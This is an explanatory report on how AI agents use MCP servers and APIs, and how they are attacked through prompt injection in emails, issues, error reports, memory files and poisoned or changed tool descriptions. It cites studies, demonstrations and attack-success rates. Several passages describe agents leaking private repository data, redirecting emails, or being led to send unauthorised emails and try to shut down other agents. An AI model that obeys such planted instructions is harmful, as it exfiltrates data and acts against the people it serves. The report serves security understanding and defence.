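# AI agents on organisational systems: the security and reliability of MCP servers and APIs

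## What happens when an AI agent connects to an organisation's systems?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. When the model's text output includes a request for an action, such as a database search, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Organisations use agents to read their documents and operate their software, and an agent needs a connection to each system it works on. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Others go directly through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs.

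In this invented example, a company's accounts department uses an invoice assistant, an agent that can read the inbox, look up supplier records, schedule payments and send email. A clerk types a request to pay this week's invoice from a paper supplier. The application the clerk types into is the host, which runs the model and decides which servers to connect. In MCP, a server is a program that offers an organisation's tools or content to agents, whatever machine it runs on, and a tool is one operation that a server offers. The company has connected two servers, one for email and one for its accounting system. The host creates a client for each server. A client is the part of the host that exchanges messages only with that server.

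Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. When the assistant looks up the paper supplier, the accounting server gets the supplier's name, but not the clerk's sentence or the email with the invoice unless the model copies them into the request.

### One request from start to finish

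The host first has to learn what the servers can do. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request and receives a list of definitions. The email server offers tools for searching, reading and sending messages, and the accounting server offers one for finding a supplier and one for scheduling a payment. A simplified definition of the payment tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "schedule_payment",
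  "description": "Schedule a bank transfer to a supplier. Find the supplier first to get its ID.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string", "description": "ID from the supplier record" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" },
      "pay_on": { "type": "string", "description": "Payment date, YYYY-MM-DD" }
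    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "amount", "pay_on"]
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool within its server, and a call must repeat it exactly. In the `description`, the server's author explains in plain language what the tool does and when to use it. The `inputSchema` lists the inputs in JSON Schema, a common notation for the structure of data. In the schema, `type` specifies that the inputs come as a set of named values, `properties` gives each input its own type and description, and `required` names the inputs that a call must include. A program can check a call against the schema, but it can't check in the same way whether the description is true, because the description is prose.

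The host combines the definitions from both servers into one list. It puts this list and the clerk's request into the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step. On each turn the model either answers or writes a tool call, a structured request to run a tool with given inputs. In the default setting, Anthropic's model Claude calls a tool when the request matches what the tool's description covers and the answer is not already in the context, according to the company's *Tool use with Claude*. The wording of a description therefore affects which tools run.

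Here the model first writes a call to search the inbox. The host passes it to the email client, the email server runs the search, and the text of the invoice comes back into the context: 1,840 euros, due on 18 December. The model then writes a call to find the supplier and gets back a record with an ID. With the amount, the date and the ID in the context, it writes the payment call, which the accounting client sends in roughly this form:

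```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "schedule_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "S-2071",
      "amount": 1840,
      "pay_on": "2026-12-18"
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the message format, JSON-RPC, which is a convention for calling a procedure in another program. The server repeats the `id` in its answer so that the client can match answers to requests. The `method` field gives the type of request, and `params` contains the `name` of the tool and the `arguments`, with one value for each input in the schema. The model chose the name and the arguments, and ordinary code in the host supplied the rest. A real message also includes the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports.

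The accounting server checks the inputs, schedules the payment and returns a result, usually a short text describing what it did. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A payment date in the past produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. A server may also request more input from the user, such as a missing detail or a confirmation, before it completes the call. In the clerk's case, the payment succeeds, the result enters the context, and the model tells the clerk. The clerk's one sentence has led to three tool calls, and the text of every step is still in the context when the clerk types the next request.

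### What a server offers, and where it runs

According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, a server can offer three things: tools, resources and prompts. A resource is content to read, such as a file or a database record. The accounting server might offer the company's payment policy, for example. A prompt is a reusable template for a request, such as one that sets out the steps of a month-end review and that the clerk can start with a click.

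Server authors can also give the model guidance through server instructions, which the maintainers describe on the Model Context Protocol blog as a user manual for the model. In November 2026 Anthropic added skills, written procedures that Claude loads when a task calls for them. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), skills can hold whole playbooks for a particular customer, and they update with the server, so users have nothing to install. The feature is still in public beta. The accounting vendor could use it to change how the accounts department's assistant pays suppliers without anyone at the company touching the assistant.

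A server runs either as a local process on the user's machine or as a remote service. The host starts a local server, usually as its only client, and exchanges messages with it through the operating system's standard input and output. A remote server receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically serves many clients at once. It normally requires a login or an access token, a string that grants its holder certain rights until it expires. The company's accounting server probably runs remotely on the vendor's machines, while a server that reads spreadsheets from the clerk's laptop would run on the laptop.

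### How this differs from a program that calls an API

Companies automated invoices long before agents existed. A programmer would write a script to extract the amount from each new message from a known supplier, compare it with the purchase order, and schedule the payment if the two matched. Such a script calls the accounting system's API, possibly the same operation that the payment tool uses. The programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance, and a colleague can read it before it runs. An email may change the amount that the script extracts but, barring a bug, cannot add a step to the sequence.

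The assistant's model chooses each call at run time instead of following a prewritten sequence. It bases the choice on the text in its context, which includes the clerk's wording, the tool descriptions and the email itself. If the supplier asks for payment in two instalments, the assistant can schedule two payments, whereas the script would stop or pay incorrectly until a programmer extended it. But any text in the context can affect which action comes next, so attackers hide instructions in the messages an agent reads.

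All of this predates MCP. OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, and Willison (2023) described the mechanism the same day. The developer sends the model a schema for each function, the model returns JSON naming the function to call, and the developer's code runs it and passes the result back. Developers still build agents this way, and OpenAI's *function calling* guide covers its current models. If the company's programmers had connected the assistant to the accounting API by function calling, the model would still choose payments based on text, and supplier emails would still enter its context.

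The two approaches also overlap in practice, because most servers are a thin layer over an API. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri et al., 2025) examined how official servers use their vendors' existing web APIs. According to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026), which reports the results, 89% of 116 official servers relied wholly or partly on such an API, and 92% of the tools only passed the call along. The median server exposed only 19% of its API's operations, so a server can limit what an agent can do, even if its author only meant to save effort.

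How an agent connects still affects security. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) compared agents built with function calling and with MCP and found substantially different attack success rates (the share of attack attempts that reach their goal). It concluded that standardisation "redistributes rather than eliminates" the risks. With function calling, the developer puts the tool definitions into each request to the model, whereas with MCP, a server that may have been written by a stranger supplies them while the agent is running.

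This run-time discovery is one thing a shared standard adds. If the accounting vendor releases a tool for credit notes, the assistant can use it as soon as the host next fetches the list of tools, without the company's programmers writing any code. A server can also notify clients that its list has changed.

A standard is commercially attractive because it makes connections reusable. Five AI applications and twenty business systems need up to a hundred separate connectors without a standard, one for each pair, but only five clients and twenty servers with it. The software company PostHog, for example, needed to build only one server for all the AI applications that call it. According to PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* for a single week, Anthropic's Claude Code made the most calls to that server (32%), followed by OpenAI's applications (17.6%) and the code editor Cursor (10%).

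The standard also makes it easy to put several servers into one context, where they are less separate than the architecture suggests. The email server cannot read the accounting server's data or send it a message, but the model receives text from both. It can therefore copy a number from an email into a payment, which an invoice assistant needs to be able to do. Blocking messages between the servers does not separate their data inside the context, so the host is responsible for keeping it apart there.

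How well hosts do that job varies, because MCP standardises the messages but leaves most of the application to its developer. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to servers. Most handled the basics the same way, with 81.1% using an official software kit to communicate with servers and 85.2% listing their servers in configuration files. But developers had no conventions to follow for human oversight, so two hosts connected to the same accounting server may give the clerk different chances to see or stop a payment.

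### From one company's project to a common standard

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed an open protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. Among Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025 and Google DeepMind announced support the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which also houses widely used open-source projects such as Kubernetes. Soria Parra remains the protocol's lead maintainer.

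The largest technical change came with the specification of 28 July 2026, which made the protocol stateless. Until then, a client opened each connection with a handshake: it sent an `initialize` request, the two sides agreed on a version and features, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client attached to every later message. This suited a single program talking to a server on the same machine, but Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that it suited large services badly. A vendor running many copies of its server could not simply send each request to whichever copy was free, because only one copy held the session. The vendor had to keep routing each client to the same copy or give all the copies a shared session store.

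The revision removed both the handshake and the protocol-level session. Each request now carries its own version and feature list, and any copy of the server can answer it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists a new `server/discover` request, which a client may use to ask about versions and features in advance. On remote connections, the web request's header now includes the tool's name. A gateway (a checkpoint between agents and servers that can log, allow or refuse each call) can therefore act on that name without opening the message.

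Servers that need to remember something between calls now give the model an identifier to pass back. If the clerk asks for twelve payments in one batch, the accounting server creates the batch and returns an identifier, which the model includes in each later call. The protocol's maintainers say this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The identifier is also one more thing the model has to copy correctly.

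Existing servers have been slow to follow. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and sent each one an old-style and a new-style request in October and again in November. In November, 549 servers revealed which version they supported, and 72.9% of those answered only the old handshake, down from 79.7% a month earlier. Part of the drop came from old servers going offline. Of the 422 servers that had answered only the old handshake in October and still revealed a version in November, 27 had added the new protocol, 16 of them under a single domain. Another 275 servers revealed nothing without a login, a group that would include any properly secured accounting server. For now, a host has to support both versions to reach most servers.

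### How much organisations use it

In the 30 days to 23 November 2026, MCP's maintainers counted more than 700 million downloads of the software kits that developers use to build clients and servers, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). The total since launch has passed 5 billion. These figures show rapid growth in development work, but they do not measure deployments, because some automated builds download a kit again every time they run and a single copy can serve an entire company.

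Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The foundation gives no absolute number, and because one request often triggers several calls, the number of people or tasks may have grown much less.

Counts of MCP servers differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what is counted as a server. The official registry held 49,562 records in October 2026. Anthropic's directory of servers that users can connect to Claude had just over 950 in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In the same month, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported over 21,000 instances detectable on the public internet but could confirm only 640 as production servers, and 41.6% of those disappeared within three days. Public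 scans also miss servers that companies keep inside their own networks. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many organisations let agents operate their systems through MCP.

### Who writes the text in the context

By the time the invoice assistant schedules a payment, its context holds text from several authors with different interests.

| Text in the context | Who writes it | Example in the invoice assistant |
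|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | The organisation, often with the host's developer | Rules on which invoices the assistant may pay |
| The request | The user | The clerk's sentence about the paper supplier |
| Tool names and descriptions, server instructions, skills | The server's author | The description of the payment tool |
| Results drawn from internal records | The organisation's staff, sometimes copying from outside | The supplier's record |
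| Results that carry outside content | An outsider | The supplier's email and invoice |
| Earlier tool calls and replies | The model | The call that searched the inbox |

The company would put its own rules first, let the clerk act within them, let the accounting vendor explain its tools, and let a supplier state what it is owed but not give the assistant orders. Nothing in the technical arrangement enforces that ranking. A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, and the software around it turns everything into that sequence before the model runs. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes one part of this process, in which the API builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the customer's own instructions. The vendor's description of the payment tool and the company's payment rules therefore reach Claude in the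 same block of text. Tool results join the sequence later, and Anthropic charges for them as tokens like the rest, according to the price list in its *Tool use (function calling)*.

The sequence includes markers that show where a user's message or a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give more weight to instructions in some positions than in others. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a tendency learned from examples. A database can receive a command and its data through separate channels, so that it never runs the data as a command, whereas a language model receives both as text in one sequence. If the supplier's invoice contains a line asking for payment to a different bank account, the model reads that line along with the clerk's request, and whether it treats the line as information or as an instruction depends on its training.

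## How can a document or message make an agent misuse its tools?

An attacker can misuse the invoice assistant by sending an email that the assistant reads, without a password or a flaw in either server. In this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content that an agent reads change what the agent does. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*).

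Suppose an attacker poses as the paper supplier and wants to know what the company pays its other suppliers.

1. The attacker emails an ordinary-looking invoice. Below the total, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph for whatever software processes the message. It presents a further task as a routine part of handling the invoice: look up the other suppliers' records and email them to an outside address.
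2. The clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoice from the paper supplier.
3. The model writes a call to search the inbox, and the email server returns the message as plain text. The white letters are now as visible to the model as the rest.
4. The model chooses its next step from a context that holds both the clerk's request and the attacker's paragraph. If it takes the paragraph as part of the job, it writes calls to look up the other suppliers.
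5. The model writes a call to send the records to the attacker, schedules the payment, and tells the clerk that the invoice is paid.

Every call in this sequence is valid. The tools exist, the inputs match their schemas, and the company authorised the assistant to use them, so neither server would reject the calls. The clerk sees the result they asked for. The payment tool limits the damage a little because it takes a supplier's ID rather than an account number, so the attacker cannot use it to send money to a new account. But a dishonest supplier already on the company's books could still try to get an invoice paid twice.

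### Why a filter cannot simply remove the instructions

In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into the command it sends to the database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, because a database can receive commands and data separately. The program sends the command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before the typed text goes into the slot as a value.

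A language model has no equivalent step. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, therefore classes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. A filter in front of the model can only estimate whether a passage is malicious. It also cannot delete every instruction, because legitimate messages are full of them. An invoice, for example, is a request to pay a certain amount by a certain date.

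Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well filters detect attacks that contain no suspicious phrases. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, and the two emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one, the sender claimed that company policy had already authorised the email assistant to reply. In the other, the sender merely mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Two widely used filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard by design, since the email alone doesn't show what the user has authorised. The result still matters for an accounts department, where a false claim of approval is an old form of fraud.

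Training the model to treat outside text as untrusted did not help in that test either. The user had asked only for a summary, so the models should not have replied to any emails. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. Neither model sent anything when the researchers gave it 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest. SecAlign seems to have learned to resist a familiar style of attack but not to check what the user had permitted.

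### Private data, outside content and a way out

How much an attacker can steal depends on what else the agent can do. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send the data to a place an attacker controls (exfiltration). If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. The agent could send the data by email or, if it can post comments, in a comment on a public web page. To steal money, an attacker needs only an agent that reads outside content and has a payment tool.

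The invoice assistant's email server has all three abilities by itself, because it can search the inbox, read strangers' messages and send replies. Suppose the company restricts the server to opening and replying to the one message the clerk has selected. A hidden instruction in that message could then be used to steal almost nothing. The accounting server, with payments switched off for the moment, holds every supplier's prices, but it takes in only text that staff have typed and cannot send anything outside the company. A reviewer who examined each server separately could reasonably approve both. But once the host connects them to the same model, an instruction in the selected message can lead the model to fetch prices through the accounting server and write them into the reply. The review therefore has to cover all the connected servers together, and has to be repeated whenever somebody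 adds one.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the combination with a single official server whose code worked as intended. GitHub stores programmers' code in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent read and change them. For the company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal information. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, meaning a bug report or request, on a public repository. The researchers filed one as an outsider would. In it, they wrote that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a passage about the author, drawn from the author's other repositories.

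The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent found the planted issue, read the private repositories and put information from them into a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anybody could read. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

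According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server used the user's account, which gave the agent access to private repositories although the task concerned only the public one. Such broad access is a problem even without an attacker. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, which removes the last obstacle to the attack.

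Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, because the server had only carried out permitted requests. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own commercial product could enforce. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, describing this as a protection against prompt injection. The scan blocks a common way of stealing credentials, but it would probably miss most of what leaked in the demonstration, because information such as a salary mentioned in ordinary prose does not look like a credential.

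### Planted error reports and instruction files

Coding agents are attractive targets because many of them can run commands on a developer's computer. In 2026 Tenet Security attacked them through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The attacker submits a fake error report that contains a supposed fix. When a developer asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent reads the fix and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet reported an 85% success rate against Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, with more than 100 confirmed executions, according to Virtual Uncle's *A Fake Error Message Can Now Hijack Your AI Coding Agent*.

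Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Sentry added a filter that blocks the specific text in Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker could presumably reword that text. Tenet considers a broader fix on Sentry's side difficult because the underlying fault is that agents treat tool output as instructions. Invariant Labs reached a similar conclusion about GitHub a year earlier.

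An attacker gains more by altering a file that agents are supposed to obey. Many coding agents start work on a project by loading a file called AGENTS.md, which developers use for standing instructions such as how to run the tests. If an outsider adds a line to this file, it appears among the developers' own rules, and the agent reads it again in the next session. Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University built 696 malicious variants of six GitHub issues from two real open-source projects. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, reports a 79% success rate for attacks on AGENTS.md. NVIDIA recommends protecting the file with security software on the developer's machine and watching for unexpected changes.

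### Instructions that persist in memory

Office agents that keep notes between sessions have an equivalent of that file. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack through such notes into four stages. An attack on the invoice assistant could start with an email announcing that the paper supplier has a new address for payment statements (injection). The assistant saves the address as a useful fact (persistence). A month later, the clerk asks it to send the supplier a statement, and the saved note returns to the context (incorporation). The assistant then sends the statement to the attacker (activation). By then the original email may be gone, and no message in the current session looks suspicious.

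Xie and colleagues built 486 such cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance systems. After the first session, they deleted the conversation and kept only what the agent had stored, then began the second session with a harmless request. Across five models, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the finance system, the agent stored the malicious content in 98.8% of attempts. The content returned to the context in 98.7% of those attempts, and it changed the outcome in 75.4% of the attempts where it returned. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall success rate, about 74%.

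Attacks that altered a fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks on the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Notes stored where the software loads them automatically always came back, while notes the agent had to search for came back about half the time. Four filters, including the Prompt Guard models, caught at most 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% in the second.

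These numbers may overstate the danger from a stranger's email, because the agent in this experiment received the malicious text as a request. Gadgil and Sunku (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found it difficult to use outside content to make an agent overwrite its memory files. But instructions already in those files worked in both current and later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measured an average attack success rate of about 50% on two agents, and the rate was higher when an agent read and wrote its memory more readily. The best time to stop these attacks therefore seems to be when the agent decides whether to save something.

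That safeguard fails if the memory points to something outsiders can edit. *Caging the Agents* recounts a case in which someone other than an agent's owner persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory file. Outsiders could still edit the document, and later additions, disguised as holidays with their own customs, led the agent to send unauthorised emails and try to shut down other agents.

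### How well the newest models resist

Model developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports they issue with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is unusually useful because it gives the number of attempts as well as the success rate. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic upgraded to Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the bottom four rows, the figure for one attempt is the average over all attempts.

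| Test | Who attacked | Success per attempt | Success over many attempts | With added injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | People in public contests, whose 1,804 best-travelling attacks the testers reused | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | A program trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
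| Coding, same scenarios | A stronger version of that program | 56.87% | 38 of 40 within 200 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen, 14 scenarios | A program trained on the test cases | 0.07% | 2 of 14 within 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Professional testers, with attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 within 10 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

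The security firm Gray Swan ran the mixed-task test and supplied the attacking programs. Attacks succeeded against the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts, and against most others in 24% to 53%. The comparison is approximate because Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had their own protections.

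The rates range from 0.1% to 57% mainly because the attackers differed. The contest attacks are a fixed set, and a model can do well against familiar attacks while still being vulnerable to new ones. The coding attacker had practised on the same scenarios it then attacked, and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker seldom knows the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each failed attempt. A company's own risk probably lies between these two figures, and closer to 57% if a determined attacker can buy the same assistant and practise on it.

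The coding results for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because a classifier passes requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger program went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. This suggests that the newer model is better at resisting attacks, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. The combined results still apply to customers, because they use both models as one system.

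Other figures also point to progress. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 such scenarios. But scores from different editions of a test do not form a single trend. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark.

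### From a rate per attempt to a yearly risk

Even when the success rate per attempt is only 0.1%, the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each malicious message succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The unrounded rate for Fable 5.1 on the mixed tasks was 0.07%, or five successes in 7,124 runs. At that rate, the formula gives 0.7% for ten attempts and about 1.0% for fifteen, which matches Gray Swan's measurements.

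If the invoice assistant reads 2,000 outside messages a month and one in a hundred carries an attack, it faces 240 attacks a year. With a 0.07% success rate per attack, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.9993²⁴⁰, or about 15%. With 1,000 attacks a year, it is about 50%. If a thousand companies ran the same assistant and each faced 240 attacks a year, roughly 150 of them would have a breach within the year. An attacker can send all of them the same email at almost no cost.

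The estimate could be too high or too low. The true rate for known attacks may be lower, because an assistant like this one uses tools rather than operating a screen, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's tool-use scenarios. Outcomes are also not fully independent. A message that fails once will probably fail again if the attacker resends it unchanged, but a competent attacker will change it, which raises *p*.

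### Will agents always be open to such attacks?

The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue the same from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it is shared. An attacker needs to give a false answer to only one of these questions, provided that answer would make the action proper if it were true. For example, an email might quote an earlier message from the clerk approving the request, though the clerk never wrote one.

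The proof compares two situations that the agent cannot tell apart with any check available to it. In one, the department head has approved a refund. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval. Because the agent receives the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*. Training can change *q*, but the two error rates always add up to one. An agent that falls for only 5% of these forgeries would refuse 95% of the matching genuine requests.

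The proof requires such a pair to exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown there will always be one. Whether there is one depends on what the agent can verify. If the assistant can look up approvals in a system that only department heads can write to, it can tell the forged approval from the real one. A clerk who receives a doubtful email does the same by telephoning the supplier on a known number. The argument shows only that an agent that must act alone on claims it cannot check will make one kind of mistake or the other, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect more such claims as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can keep inventing contexts while each method of verification covers only some of them.

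In their experiments on models of early 2026, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it to read emails but not to send them. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 emails, revising after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It usually forged a message from the user inside a quoted thread. The same emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

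These results are compatible with the 0.1% in Anthropic's card because the tests measure different things. The contest attacks aimed at serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data, and a model may recognise that a stranger's text should not lead to that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian counted any unauthorised email as a success, even a polite acknowledgement, which a model has much less reason to suspect. Their attacker could also adapt. The card also reports that, in Anthropic's behavioural tests, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Models have become much better at resisting instructions that look out of place, but there is only weak evidence that they have become better at resisting plausible lies.

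Clearer instructions from the user help with some of these mistakes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave agents 100 email threads, none containing an attack, in which a colleague made two requests. The agent was allowed to carry out one, but the other required writing to an outsider without permission. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. The company could give the invoice assistant the same rule in one sentence. However, the model would process both the rule and a forged approval as text, so the approval could still override the rule. A check in software outside the model would apply whatever the email contained.

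## Can a server deceive the agent that uses it?

An attacker who writes a connected server can reach the invoice assistant more easily than one who emails it. An email has no effect until the assistant opens it, but the host puts the server's tool definitions into the context with every request. In an attack called tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the descriptions or other data of the server's tools. The model reads all of this text, while the clerk usually sees only a tool's name or a short summary.

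The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, shortly before the company's GitHub demonstration. The researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to the code editor Cursor. In the tool's description, they told the model to read two files on the user's computer, one with credentials for other servers and one with a private login key, and to copy the contents into an extra input. Cursor's agent did so, and the tool call sent the contents to the malicious server. The confirmation box did not show the full inputs, so a user approving the addition could not see that the call would also send the private key.

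### Where a server can place misleading text

A poisoned tool can do harm without ever being called. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a malicious server with a similar adding tool. This time the adding tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, all messages sent with the other server's email tool had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. If someone in the accounts department added a currency converter to the invoice assistant, a sentence in the converter's description could redirect payment confirmations even if the clerk never converted any currency. The log would show calls only to the company's own email server.

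The instruction can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how a description can make the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". A tester who never types the phrase would find nothing wrong.

The description of a single input can also mislead the model. The converter might require an amount and a "reference", and describe the reference as the supplier's name, bank details and last three invoices. The model would then send this data in an ordinary call to a tool the clerk wanted to use.

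A server also writes the results of its tools, and can put instructions in them much as an outsider can put instructions in an email. It can return false information as well. If the converter gives the wrong exchange rate, the assistant pays the wrong amount, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions won't catch the error because the result contains none.

Finally, a server can copy a trusted tool's name. Tool names identify tools only within one server, so a malicious server can offer its own `send_email` tool alongside the genuine one. Depending on the software that combines the servers' tool lists, the agent may get both tools, only one of them, or an error. If the agent uses the malicious tool, it sends the text of the company's emails to the wrong server.

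### A description that changes after approval

A server can change its tool descriptions after a user has read them and approved the server. Security researchers call this a rug pull. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to their own server, whose only tool returned a random fact of the day.

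1. When the malicious server first started, its description of the tool was accurate and harmless. The user approved it.
2. When the server started a second time, it sent a new description with a false rule about WhatsApp. Every message had to go to a certain number, supposedly a relay, and had to include the user's recent chats. The host did not alert the user to the change.
3. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model wrote a call to the trusted WhatsApp server, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the text.
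4. The confirmation box showed a phone number and the word "Hi". The chat history came after a long run of spaces, so the user could see it only by scrolling to the right.

The fact-of-the-day tool never ran. The malicious server only had to answer a request for its list of tools, so isolating it from the rest of the computer would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the chats either, because the agent sent them to the attacker as an ordinary message.

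Beurer-Kellner and Fischer also stole the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. They found this slightly harder and suggested that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. If so, a server's author has an advantage over someone who can only send the assistant an email.

### How malicious servers reach organisations

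These attacks work only if someone connects the malicious server. Employees often find servers in public registries and install them as packages, which are bundles of code that a program downloads and runs. In one documented case, a package's familiar name was enough to mislead them.

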